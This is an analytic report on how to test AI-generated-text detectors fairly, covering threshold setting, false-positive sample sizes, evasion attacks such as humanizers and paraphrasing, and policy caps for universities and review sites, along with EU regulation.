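A report should give the true-positive rate (TPR) at more than one false-positive rate (FPR), because buyers differ in how many false flags they can accept. Log-rank, for example, looks useless at an FPR of 1% and mediocre at 5%. Some detectors can't reach the lowest FPRs. In Dugan and colleagues' test, Fast-DetectGPT's FPR never fell below 0.88% and Originality's never fell below 0.62%, so neither has a TPR to report at an FPR of 0.5%.

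### Setting the threshold and keeping it fixed

The same threshold can produce very different false-positive rates in different detectors. *Who Writes What* (2025) reproduces rates from *RAID* with every detector's threshold set to 0.5. Binoculars flagged none of the human texts, RADAR 3.5%, Fast-DetectGPT 23.2% and GLTR 99.3%. Differences in their detection rates at 0.5 would mostly reflect how each developer had scaled the scores.

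Testers use the scores of unaltered human texts to set each threshold, and they need a separate set of human texts for the test itself. If a tester picks the threshold that flags exactly 1% of the human texts in the test, the false-positive rate will be 1% because the tester chose it, and the test provides no evidence of how often the detector will flag new human essays.

Shill and Nandi, for example, set Binoculars' threshold on the first half of their unaltered human texts. Without any further adjustment, it flagged:

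- 6 of the 720 human texts in the second half (0.8%)
- 531 of the 720 unaltered machine texts (74%)
- 886 of the 1,440 human texts with invisible characters added (62%)

The threshold has to stay fixed because nobody who uses a detector knows which texts someone has altered. A tester who chooses a new threshold for each attack uses information that a teacher would not have and hides any increase in false accusations. According to Shill and Nandi, the original *DetectRL* study chose a threshold for every condition using the test texts themselves, so it could not show a change in the false-positive rate.

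The same applies to a detector's other settings. In *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026) limit how far any one token can lower a text's score, so that a few odd words can't outweigh the rest of the evidence. Fitting this limit to the type of attack raised the detection rate of a detector based on token ranks by 30 percentage points on texts with swapped capitals, at a target false-positive rate of 5%. However, a university that doesn't know which attack to expect could not choose the best limit in advance.

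*Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* reports results with two kinds of threshold. Its main results use a threshold chosen on each test set, which shows how well a detector could do if someone already knew the best threshold for those texts. A further experiment uses one threshold per detector, chosen on 2,000 human and 2,000 machine texts and applied unchanged to three test sets, two of them from other collections. A customer's experience will be closer to the second experiment.

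When a commercial detector returns only labels, the tester still has to decide which labels count as a flag. GPTZero labels a text "AI", "Mixed" or "Human" and gives its confidence as low, medium or high. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found a very low false-positive rate for the "AI" label, but also counting "Mixed" and accepting less confident verdicts raised the rate about tenfold. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* sorted Pangram's labels into three groups and put "Likely AI" in the mixed group, so only "Highly Likely AI" and "AI" counted as AI-generated. Another tester could reasonably have included "Likely AI" and reported more AI-generated articles from the same output.

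### How many human texts a false-positive claim needs

Suppose a detector flags none of the n human texts in a test. Its true false-positive rate could still be above zero. If that rate is p, and the texts are independent of one another, the chance of seeing no false flags is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

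This is the 95% upper limit, and statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three.

| Claimed false-positive rate | Human texts needed, with no false flags |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 300 |
| 0.5% | about 600 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |

Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of Epoch AI's 495 human passages. That sample is large enough to support a claim that each detector's false positive rate on similar passages is below about 0.6%, but too small to support a claim of 0.1%.

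These are minimum numbers, because a single false flag raises the limit to about 4.7 ÷ n, and supporting a 1% claim then takes about 470 texts. If a detector flags three of 300 human texts, its measured rate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%. Three hundred essays by 30 students are also weaker evidence than 300 essays by different people, since a detector that mistakes one student's style for AI writing may flag all ten of that student's essays.

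When a detector flags none of the human-written texts in a test, the upper limit on its false-flag rate is about 3 divided by the number of those texts, at 95% confidence. Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial has had, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it applies to subgroups too. If a university tests 300 human-written essays, 30 of them by second-language writers, and sees no false flags, the upper limit is about 1% overall but about 10% for the second-language writers.

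The rule of three assumes that the tester fixed the threshold before looking at these texts. A tester who raises the threshold until the last false flag disappears can't then use the rule on the same texts.

Setting the threshold also takes a large sample. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, simulated a detector's scores, used samples of different sizes to set thresholds for a 1% false-positive rate, and measured the rate each threshold actually produced. They repeated this 200 times for each sample size.

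| Human texts used to set the threshold | Actual false-positive rate in the middle 95% of trials |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02% to 3.71% |
| 500 | 0.28% to 2.15% |
| 1,000 | 0.52% to 1.78% |
| 2,000 | 0.64% to 1.37% |

The average false positive rate stayed close to 1% at every sample size, but a university sets its threshold only once and could easily be unlucky. With 100 texts, its threshold might flag almost four times as many honest students as intended. Janga and Zhan's procedure, which guarantees the average rate, needs at least 99 human texts for a 1% threshold. With exactly 99, the threshold equals the highest of their scores. The simulated scores came from a simple statistical model, but real texts showed the same pattern. When Binoculars' threshold was set for a 5% rate from 100 texts, the actual rate ranged from 1.9% to 10.2%, and with 1,500 texts it ranged from 4.0% to 5.7%.

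### Confidence intervals for results under attack

A detection rate measured on altered texts is uncertain because another sample of machine texts would give a slightly different rate, and another sample of human texts would give a slightly different threshold. Many reported intervals account only for the variation in machine texts.

An interval that ignores uncertainty in the threshold can make an ordinary result look like a failure. In one of Janga and Zhan's tests, a Binoculars threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate flagged 6.8% of human texts, with a 95% interval of 5.4% to 8.5%. The interval excludes 5%, but it treats the threshold as exact, when the threshold depends on which documents were used to set it. When they divided the documents at random 300 more times and set a new threshold each time, the rate averaged 4.95%.

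Shill and Nandi used bootstrapping to account for both sources of uncertainty. A bootstrap draws a new sample of the same size from the tester's own texts, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result. They did this 1,000 times, setting a new threshold each time, and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. For the log-likelihood detector on human texts with invisible characters, their figure was 98%, with an interval of 87% to 100%. Treating the threshold as exact would have narrowed the interval to about 97% to 99%. Each repetition still kept the threshold fixed under attack, because it was set on unaltered human texts and then applied to every attack.

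To measure how much an attack changed detection, the tester should compare each altered text with its own original. Binoculars' detection rate fell from 74% to 68% after paraphrasing, and the interval for that drop is 0.8 to 12.9 percentage points. The interval excludes zero, so the drop is probably real, but it could be trivial or twice the estimate. Comparing separate intervals for the two rates is less reliable. With 720 texts and an exact threshold, those intervals would be about 71% to 77% and 65% to 71%. They overlap slightly, so a reader might wrongly conclude that nothing had changed. *MGTEVAL* (2026), a platform for testing detectors, makes the paired comparison easy by storing each altered text with a record of its original and the type of attack.

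All these intervals account only for random variation in which texts were chosen. They don't cover humanizers released after the test or essays unlike those in it.

### The average attack, the worst attack and the best attack for each text

A report on 11 attacks usually sums up the results in one number. The table gives five of Shill and Nandi's detectors' detection rates on unaltered text, along with their average and worst rates across the attacks, at thresholds set for a 1% false-positive rate.

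| Detector | Unaltered text | Average over 11 attacks | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 74% | 62% | 16% (look-alike characters) |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-Neo) | 69% | 47% | 6% (invisible characters) |
| Lastde | 41% | 30% | 9% (synonyms) |
| RADAR | 24% | 16% | 0% (look-alike or invisible characters) |
| Log-likelihood | 21% | 22% | 6% (paraphrase) |

A detector's average detection rate across attacks depends on which attacks the tester includes, and *RAID* includes several that hardly affect Binoculars. Without British spellings, misspellings, shuffled digits and extra paragraph breaks, Binoculars' average falls from 62% to 56%. The log-likelihood detector's average is slightly higher than its rate on unaltered text because it flags nearly every text that contains invisible characters, whether a person or a model wrote it.

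The number of texts per attack can distort an average. Suppose a tester has 1,000 texts with misspellings, of which the detector Binoculars catches 72%, and 100 with look-alike characters, of which it catches 16%. Pooling all the texts gives a detection rate of 67%, but averaging the two attacks' rates gives 44%.

Which attack is worst depends on the measure. Synonym swaps hurt Binoculars most by AUROC, but look-alike characters do far more damage by TPR at a 1% false-positive rate. Cleaning the text restores nearly all of Binoculars' detection of texts with look-alike characters, leaving synonym swaps as the worst attack, at 30%.

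Even the worst result can understate the danger if the attacker chooses a different attack for each text, as in the earlier calculation for Pangram. In a hypothetical test of five machine-written essays, the detector responds like this:

| Essay | Synonyms | Paraphrase | Look-alike characters | Attacker picks the best for each essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | caught | missed | caught | missed |
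| B | missed | caught | caught | missed |
| C | caught | caught | missed | missed |
| D | caught | missed | caught | missed |
| E | caught | caught | caught | caught |
| Share caught | 80% | 60% | 80% | 20% |

The detector catches 73% of the essays on average over the three attacks and 60% under the worst single attack, but an attacker who picks the best version of each essay gets four of the five through. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, describes the same problem for attacks on machine-learning systems in general and calls the combined attack "attack bundling". If 100 attacks are tested on 100 texts and each fools the detector on a different one, the worst attack has a success rate of 1%, but an attacker who can choose among them succeeds on every text. Carlini and colleagues also recommend counting success separately for each example. A tester can do this without running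 any new attacks, by counting the texts that the detector caught under all of them.

The right way to summarize results across attacks depends on what the attacker knows and can do. Goodfellow notes that bundling assumes the attacker can try several attacks on a text and see which works. This fits someone who can check each version against the detector, or a similar one, and choose the best attack for each text. A student who gets one try at an unknown detector can't do that, so the detector's average result over plausible attacks is a reasonable estimate. If the student knows which detector the university uses and what usually defeats it, the result against the most effective attack is a better guide.

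Publishing both the average and the worst result takes little extra work. Duan and colleagues did so for their few-shot detector, and its lead over earlier detectors was more than twice as large against the worst attack as on average. Publishing only one of the two results would have misled readers about how much the new training method helped.

### Breaking the results down

Shill and Nandi tested nine detectors on unaltered text from *RAID*'s 11 models, each with two ways of choosing tokens. Binoculars' AUROC ranged from a perfect 1.000 on ChatGPT's text in its best setting to 0.430, worse than guessing, on randomly sampled text from MPT. That gap is about three times the drop in AUROC from the most damaging attack on Binoculars. For eight of the nine detectors, the choice of generator mattered more than any attack. The extremes are imprecise because the 720 machine texts provide only about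 33 for each of the 22 combinations, and comparing the best with the worst exaggerates the gap. But a tester who used only ChatGPT's text would not have seen the problem.

An overall detection rate may not reflect how well a detector works on any one generator's text. In Janga and Zhan's test, with a target false-positive rate of 5%, the log-likelihood detector caught 36% of 200-token machine texts overall, but 61% of those by a Llama model and 11.5% of those by a Mistral model.

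**By length.** Many detectors average a value over all the tokens in a text, and an average over fewer tokens varies more. More of the human texts then score above the threshold by chance. If the threshold gives the intended false-positive rate at length n₀, and human texts have the same average score at every length, Janga and Zhan show that the rate at length n is approximately:

FPR(n) = 1 − Φ(z × √(n ÷ n₀))

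Here z is how many standard deviations the threshold lies above the average human score at length n₀, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. A threshold that flags 1% of human texts at 200 tokens (z = 2.33) would flag 5% at 100 tokens and 12% at 50.

With real texts, a Binoculars threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate at 200 tokens flagged 29% of 10-token human texts, compared with the 36% the formula predicts. The log-likelihood detector flagged only 1%, because it gives short human texts much lower scores on average. Its users would falsely accuse fewer people but miss nearly all short machine texts. Short texts don't always lead to more false accusations, so each detector needs its own error rates by text length.

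Reporting false-positive rates by domain matters because a single threshold can produce the intended rate overall while flagging too many texts in some domains and too few in others. At 50 tokens, Janga and Zhan's log-likelihood threshold flagged 4.9% of human texts overall, close to the intended rate, but 13.2% of Wikipedia passages and 0.8% of news articles. A university that sets one threshold for chemistry reports and personal essays could be unfair to one group of students without the overall rate showing it.

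Results should be reported separately for each detector family. Invisible characters raised the log-likelihood detector's catch rate from 21% to 95% but lowered the RoBERTa classifier's from 23% to zero, so an average of the two would be meaningless. Reports should also name the model a detector runs on, because changing it can reverse the result. Look-alike characters raised Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC by 0.230 when it ran on GPT-2 but lowered it by 0.304 when it ran on GPT-Neo.

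Breaking results down by group divides the sample, and some groups may be too small to support a conclusion. At 200 tokens, Janga and Zhan had only 26 human news articles for testing. Even with no false flags among 26 texts, the upper limit on the false-flag rate would be about 11%. Testers who want results for a particular group have to collect enough texts from that group beforehand. If they calculate 20 intervals at the 95% level, about one will miss the true value by chance. They should therefore repeat the test on new texts before reporting that a detector is biased against a group such as law students.

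### How much detail about the attacks to publish

Carlini and colleagues want researchers to release their full code and models, because even careful evaluations can contain subtle mistakes that only other people will find. Re-creating unpublished work is also slow. In an earlier review of defences for image classifiers, the reviewers spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as evaluating them. Outside scrutiny is just as useful for tests of AI-text detectors, and some of these tests come from companies that sell detectors or humanizers.

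Reporting results is difficult because a working attack on a detector is also a humanizer. Tufts and colleagues worry that even their results could embolden people to use AI where they shouldn't, by showing how unreliable detectors are. They published anyway to encourage better methods. Withholding the results would also have left honest students without evidence they might need to contest a flag.

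A tester can publish detailed results without publishing the attack. Shill and Nandi plan to release all 724,096 of their scores, the lists of sampled texts and the analysis code. With every text's score before and after each attack, anyone can choose a different threshold, find the worst attack or recalculate the intervals. Scores can't show whether the altered texts kept their meaning or whether a bug weakened an attack. An independent researcher needs the texts and the attack code to check that, and the tester can share them under an agreement.

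Testers have little reason to withhold attacks that are already public, such as the 11 in *RAID*. If a new attack defeats a product in use, the tester could give the code to the vendor first and publish the type of change, the access it required, its success rate and how much it damaged the text. Universities would then know about the weakness while the vendor works on it. A vendor may fix only the exact attack it received, so the tester should keep some variants back for a second test.

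Testers should also keep some of the test data secret. Dugan and colleagues published 10% of *RAID* without labels, so developers can submit their detectors' scores but can't see the answers. Their leaderboard also lists detectors trained on *RAID* separately from the rest.

### What a report should disclose

Carlini and colleagues published a checklist for evaluations like these, with the warning that a completely ineffective defence could probably satisfy every item. A complete report on a detector can likewise describe a bad test, but without the following information a reader can't tell whether the test was good:

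- The threat model, because a miss rate for attackers who can't query the detector doesn't apply to those who can.
- The attacks, with their strength and a separate result for each, because an average depends on which attacks the tester chose. If the tester withholds the method, the report should at least give the type of change.
- The quality checks, because a detector shouldn't get the blame for missing a text that the attack turned into nonsense.
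- The source of the threshold, including which human texts set it, whether it stayed fixed under attack and which labels counted as flags, because the false-positive rate depends on all of these.
- The detector's version, any underlying model and the dates of the test, because vendors change their products and a result may not apply to the current one.
- Any normalisation of the text before scoring, because cleaning can turn a devastating attack into a harmless one.
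- The number of human and machine texts, overall and in each subgroup, with confidence intervals, because zero false flags in 50 texts and zero in 5,000 support very different claims.

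## What a passed test shows, and how it bears on the decision to deploy

A passed test shows only that the attacks in it failed. The detector still has a weakness if another attack can get a machine-written essay past it without ruining the essay.

This difference has already mattered for a defence against paraphrasing that Krishna and colleagues proposed in 2023, a retrieval system that searches a model's past output. The system still worked well after one round of paraphrasing. But when Sadasivan and colleagues paraphrased texts up to five times and kept the lowest-scoring version of each, its accuracy fell from 100% to below 60%. Repeated paraphrasing also cut a watermark's detection rate from 99.3% to 9.7% at a 1% false-positive rate. Human raters judged that about 70% of the paraphrases preserved the content well, so a strict limit on damage to the text would have reduced both drops.

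A pass is still worth something, but how much depends on how likely the test was to find a weakness. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that a cheap way to evade a detector exists. A fixed list of old attacks might find it one time in five, and a team that adapts its attacks to the detector four times in five. After a pass:

chance of a weakness = (0.5 × chance that the test misses it) ÷ (0.5 × chance that the test misses it + 0.5)

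A pass on the fixed list lowers the chance that the detector is vulnerable to evasion only from 50% to 44%, while a pass against the adaptive team lowers it to 17%. The inputs are guesses, but a buyer who doesn't know how hard the testers tried has no reason to feel much reassured by a pass.

### Limits on every possible detector

Tests can include only known attacks, but a theorem can also cover attacks that nobody has invented yet. Sadasivan and colleagues proved that the performance of any detector is limited by how much human and machine writing differ, measured by total variation distance (TV). TV is the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between the probability that a machine-written text is in the set and the probability that a human-written one is. It is 0 if people and the model write every text with the same probability, and 1 if they never write the same text.

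The texts that a detector flags are one such set. The chance that a machine text belongs to it is the true-positive rate, and the chance that a human text does is the false-positive rate, so the two can't differ by more than TV:

TPR ≤ FPR + TV

If a detector reached this limit at every false-positive rate, up to the maximum of 100%, the area under its ROC curve would be the highest possible AUROC:

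AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

For a TV of 0.2, that gives 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 81% |

The theorem holds for any two sources of text, so "human" could mean one student and "machine" could mean a model trained to imitate that student.

The conclusion that detection is becoming hopeless also depends on TV shrinking as models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues found that larger models came closer to the true distribution in an artificial language with three-token texts. Larger versions of GPT-2 also came closer to human web text, but to make the calculation possible, the researchers had to sort all tokens into five groups and compare only the sequences of groups. This sorting discards most of what distinguishes one text from another, so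 the real distances could be much larger. The researchers acknowledge that TV is extremely difficult to estimate for real text. Chat training may also push models away from ordinary writing, as the low perplexity of ChatGPT's texts in *RAID* suggests.

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) accepts the theorem but rejects the pessimistic conclusion, because a detector can often examine more than one text from the same source. If the TV for a single text is above 0, the TV between a human-written collection and an AI-written one approaches 1 as the number of independent texts grows. The number of texts needed grows roughly as 1 ÷ (single-text TV)², so halving the single-text TV quadruples the number needed.

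Suppose a feature appears in 60% of a model's posts and 40% of people's. It is nearly useless for judging one post, but a platform that flags accounts with the feature in at least 52 of 100 posts will catch about 96% of machine-run accounts and wrongly flag about 1% of human ones.

Chakraborty and colleagues' argument is convincing for social media accounts, which are their own example. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey of both results, agrees that the pessimistic reading neglects the number and length of the texts. But a teacher often has only one essay. A longer essay helps, though its sentences aren't independent of one another. Combining a student's essays from a whole term helps only if the student used a model for most of them.

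Neither result shows how well a given product works, because nobody knows the total variation distance between human and model writing for the texts it will receive. Even if that distance were known, the theorem limits only the best possible detector, which would need the exact probability of a person or the model writing each text, and a real product can do far worse.

A test can put a lower limit on TV. Karr and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.98 when Pangram distinguished 2013–2015 abstracts from versions that a model had polished. By the formula, the TV between those two kinds of text is at least about 0.8. When a humanizer then defeats Pangram, its rewrites may be almost indistinguishable from human writing, or they may only lack the patterns that Pangram relies on. A buyer can't learn from the theorem which is true, but it matters because retraining could help only in the second case.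 The second seems more likely for today's humanizers, given that five experienced readers misjudged only one of 300 articles in a set that included humanized text.

### Two studies with opposite verdicts

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (August 2025), Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas found that Pangram rarely mistook human text for AI text or the reverse, and that it still detected AI text after a humanizer had rewritten it. A year later, Karr and colleagues concluded that detectors fail when used for academic integrity. Both studies tested Pangram and GPTZero. Where the table gives two figures, the first is Pangram's.

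| | Jabarian and Imas | Karr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Human texts | 1,992 passages from before 2020: reviews, blogs, news, novels and résumés | 642 research abstracts: 306 from 2013–2015 and 336 from 2023–2025 |
| Machine texts | New passages by four models | Polished, rewritten and new abstracts by one model |
| Version of Pangram | May 2025 | 3.2 |
| Human texts flagged at a threshold of 0.5 | 0% and 0.7% | Older: 0% and 0%. Recent: 14.9% and 8.9% |
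| Wholly machine-written texts missed at a threshold of 0.5 | 1.3–2.7% and 0.3–2.9% | 2.6–2.7% and 15–16% |
| Humanized machine texts missed | 0–5% and 26–77% | 96.6–98.5% and 96% |
| Polished human texts flagged | Not tested | 64–80% and 38–49% |

In both studies, Pangram flagged no older human writing and missed fewer than 3% of undisguised texts that a model had written from scratch. Karr and colleagues found higher overall miss rates before humanizing, mostly because they also tested abstracts that a model had reworked, which Jabarian and Imas did not.

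The two studies used different humanizers, and the one in the later study may have been better. In one sample reproduced by Jabarian and Imas, their humanizer invented a witness at a legislative hearing and added a sentence that makes no sense. Karr and colleagues didn't check whether their humanizer preserved the meaning, so its rewrites may have been just as bad. The studies also used different kinds of text and different versions of Pangram, so we can't tell which of these differences explains the results. Both results can be true, but neither supports a general claim about humanizers. Jabarian and Imas should have limited their claim that Pangram is robust to "humanizers" to the one they tried.

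The disagreement over polished text is about how to label it. If a polished abstract counts as machine-written, Karr and colleagues explain, Pangram caught 80.1% of the recent ones and missed 19.9%. If it counts as the author's own work with some help, the same flags mean that 80.1% of these authors risk an accusation. Karr and colleagues warn that it would be a "category error" to treat the 80.1% and the 96% miss rate after humanizing as two errors of one test, because polished text is labeled human in the first and machine-written in the second.

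Jabarian and Imas tested no recent human writing, so their results don't conflict with the 14.9% flag rate. Karr and colleagues stress that these flags aren't confirmed false positives, since some authors probably used AI. Yet in an appendix they call the rates inconsistent with vendors' claims of under 1%, which would follow only if most of the flagged abstracts were human-written. Pangram flagged 26.6% of recent theology abstracts and 2.1% of recent chemistry ones. Theologians may use AI more, or their style may have changed in a way that causes false positives. A fixed bias against their prose is unlikely, because Pangram flagged no theology abstracts from 2013–2015.

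Funding doesn't explain the different verdicts. Jabarian and Imas had support from two University of Chicago centres and a Google research programme, and declare no conflicts of interest. Google makes one of the models they tested but none of the detectors. Karr and colleagues reached a verdict unfavourable to the company that had let them use its software.

Most of the apparent conflict between the two studies arises because the researchers asked different questions. Jabarian and Imas asked whether software can tell wholly human text from wholly machine-written text, and in both studies Pangram could. Karr and colleagues asked whether a score can prove misconduct by a student who may have had permitted help or used a humanizer, and their results are good evidence that it can't.

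### Policy caps

Under Jabarian and Imas's policy cap, the buyer fixes the highest tolerable error rate before looking at any product. A tester then sets each detector's threshold to meet the cap and compares how much machine text each one misses. The table shows Jabarian and Imas's results for caps on false positives, with the range across the four models.

| Detector | Missed with a 0.5% cap | Missed with a 1% cap | Missed with a 5% cap |
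|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1–0.35% | 0.05–0.3% | 0–0.1% |
| Originality | 0.8–23% | 0.4–13.7% | 0–0.8% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 0.2–2.9% | 0.2–2.9% |

GPTZero was excellent when false positives were capped at 1%, but useless when the cap was 0.5%. It flagged the same 0.7% of human texts at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so the only way to get below 0.5% was to flag nothing at all. A buyer therefore has to choose the cap before seeing the results. Otherwise, a vendor could suggest whichever cap favors its product.

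Jabarian and Imas set the thresholds on the same texts they used to compare the detectors, so a buyer can't expect exactly these rates on new writing. Their sample of 1,992 human texts is also too small to test their strictest cap, 0.01%, because a single false flag is a rate of 0.05%. Pangram exceeded the cap with one false flag.

They suggest a strict cap for education, reasoning that students could then use tools such as Grammarly and seldom be flagged. Karr and colleagues' results count against this. On the older abstracts, Pangram flagged none of the originals, which would satisfy any cap, but 64% of the polished versions. On the recent abstracts, raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 lowered the share of polished versions flagged only from 85% to 80%. If a university allows polishing, it needs a separate cap for polished work.

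It also needs a minimum detection rate on altered text, since a detector that never flags anything meets every cap on false positives.

### A university and a spam filter

The figures in these two cases are hypothetical, apart from one borrowed from Karr and colleagues.

A university receives 10,000 essays a year. Because a flag starts a misconduct inquiry, the university caps flags at 0.1% of unaided essays and 1% of essays that students have polished with a model, which its rules allow. The attackers are students who buy humanizers and can pay a seller to check their scores. The university decides that the detector is worth having only if it catches at least half of humanized essays.

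In its test, the detector flags 0.1% of unaided essays, 95% of unaltered machine-written ones, 5% of humanized ones and 64% of polished ones. The 64% figure matches Karr and colleagues' lowest result for Pangram.

| Kind of essay | Number | Flags |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 7,000 | 7 |
| Polished within the rules | 2,000 | 1,280 |
| Machine-written, unaltered | 500 | 475 |
| Machine-written, humanized | 500 | 25 |

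The detector meets the first cap, but 72% of the students it flags followed the rules, so the university should not deploy it. The detector may flag fewer than 64% of essays with lighter corrections, but even a 10% rate would produce 200 flags on permitted work, ten times what the cap allows. If the university banned polishing, more than 99% of the flags would be correct, but the detector would still miss 95% of humanized essays and so fail the university's other condition.

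*Heads we win, tails you lose* (2026), a journal article on detectors in education, argues that detector scores don't meet the balance of probabilities, the standard of proof in misconduct cases. In this example, a flag would very probably be right if all AI use were banned, but would probably be wrong if students were allowed to polish their writing with AI.

Some universities have already decided against using AI detectors. *Catching the wrong students*, an article from the British higher-education think tank HEPI, reports that the University of Waterloo in Canada dropped Turnitin's AI detection in September 2025 because it was unreliable and risked wrongful accusations. Curtin University in Australia followed in January 2026. The article urges British universities to do the same.

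For the spam filter, suppose a site receives 100,000 product reviews a day, including 20,000 that sellers generated with a model. A flagged review waits for a moderator, so a mistake delays an honest customer's review by a few hours. The site can accept a false-positive rate of up to 2%. Its moderators can read 10,000 reviews a day, and it wants to catch at least 30% of altered reviews.

The site's attackers have better access to the detector than the students do. They run many accounts and see which reviews appear, so they can use every review they post to test it. In the test, a team with the same access gets 60% of its reviews past the detector. If every seller matched that rate, the detector would flag 8,000 machine-written reviews and 1,600 human ones each day. The moderators could handle that many, so the site can deploy the detector despite its miss rate.

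That decision might have to change if the sellers get better at evading the detector. If it catches only 10% of their reviews, it will flag 2,000 and still delay 1,600 honest ones, and the site should retrain it or switch it off. The site could also combine the scores of all the reviews from one account, as Chakraborty and colleagues suggest, although sellers can respond by opening more accounts.

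Reviews are often very short, which makes the 2% cap harder to meet. On passages under 50 words, Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram wrongly flagged 1.9% of human-written Amazon reviews and 2.5% of human-written restaurant reviews, though the two samples together had only about 160 passages. Their cost estimate is also too low for a site like this, because it leaves out the fees for checking human reviews. They divide the fee for one passage by the detection rate, which gives about one cent per review caught at their price of $0.0038 for an Amazon review and a 40% detection rate. With the human reviews included, the site would spend $383 a day to catch 8,000 reviews, or nearly five cents each.

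### Who should run the test, and when to repeat it

A vendor can test its detector most thoroughly, because its engineers can see the internals and fix the flaws they find, but it also has the strongest reason to choose easy texts. Karr and colleagues collected vendors' claims, including 99.98% accuracy on AI text for Pangram and a false-positive rate of 0.08% for GPTZero, both from the companies' own benchmarks. Such figures may be accurate for the benchmark texts but still be a poor guide to how the detectors would perform on, for example, writing from a theology department.

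An independent body can test competing products against the same attacks and publish results that a vendor would rather withhold. Jabarian and Imas want regular public audits, "similar to stress tests in banking", so that users can reset their thresholds before abuse becomes widespread. However, fees limit such work. Karr and colleagues kept their study to a few hundred abstracts because of the cost of detection and humanizing.

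Only the buyer has its writers' texts and knows what its rules allow. A university shouldn't have to invent attacks, but it should measure false flags on its own students' essays, including polished ones. The most sensible division of work is for the vendor to test with full knowledge of the detector, an independent body to try to break it, and the buyer to check the result against its caps. If no independent body has tested a product, the buyer can hire one or decline to use the detector as grounds for punishment.

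The results also expire. The University of Kentucky's guidance on detectors notes that their effectiveness changes as AI tools appear, change and disappear, often in much less than a semester. An annual test would miss most of these changes, but the buyer doesn't have to repeat everything each time:

- After the release of a popular new generator, the tester needs new machine-written texts. The scores of the old human texts stay the same as long as the detector does.
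- A new version of the detector can change every score, so the tester has to set the threshold again and repeat the whole test.
- When a new humanizer becomes popular, the tester should run both machine and human texts through it.

To catch unannounced changes to the detector, the buyer can rescore the same small set of texts each month. If the scores change, the buyer can stop acting on flags until it has retested the detector.

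### What the law requires in late 2026

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act comes close to requiring such tests, but for a different kind of detector. Companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can recognise it, and the marking must be as robust and reliable as is technically feasible. The law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), gives the starting date as August 2, 2026 for new systems and December 2, 2026 for those already on the market.

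The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out how companies can comply. Signing is voluntary, as the Commission's web page on the code explains. Companies that sign promise to test their marks, and the tools that detect them, before releasing a system and regularly afterwards. The tests must cover paraphrasing, look-alike characters, and deliberate attempts to remove or forge a mark. Companies can use their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist, and can choose whether to involve outside experts.

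These promises cover only the marks a company puts in its own output. Pangram, GPTZero and Turnitin sell detectors that look for unmarked machine-written text, which the code's drafters call forensic detection. The code makes forensic detection optional because the drafters did not consider it mature enough to meet the Act's requirements. A company that only sells such a detector therefore has no duty under Article 50(2) to test it against evasion, and neither does a university that buys one.

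Companies that sign the code must let educational institutions use their detection tools for free and without a limit on requests. For plain text, they may restrict access to verified experts, which include educational organisations. A university could then also check an essay for watermarks, although a student could remove them by paraphrasing or use a model that doesn't add them.

The EU AI Act's stricter rules for high-risk systems, which include requirements for accuracy and robustness, will apply to some uses in education. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the EU has postponed these rules from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes detecting prohibited behaviour by students during tests, but it is unclear whether that covers software that scores an essay written at home. In the United States, the FTC's order against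 Workado requires evidence for advertised accuracy but binds only that company. For now, buyers who want evidence that a detector withstands evasion have to require it in the contract or test the detector themselves.
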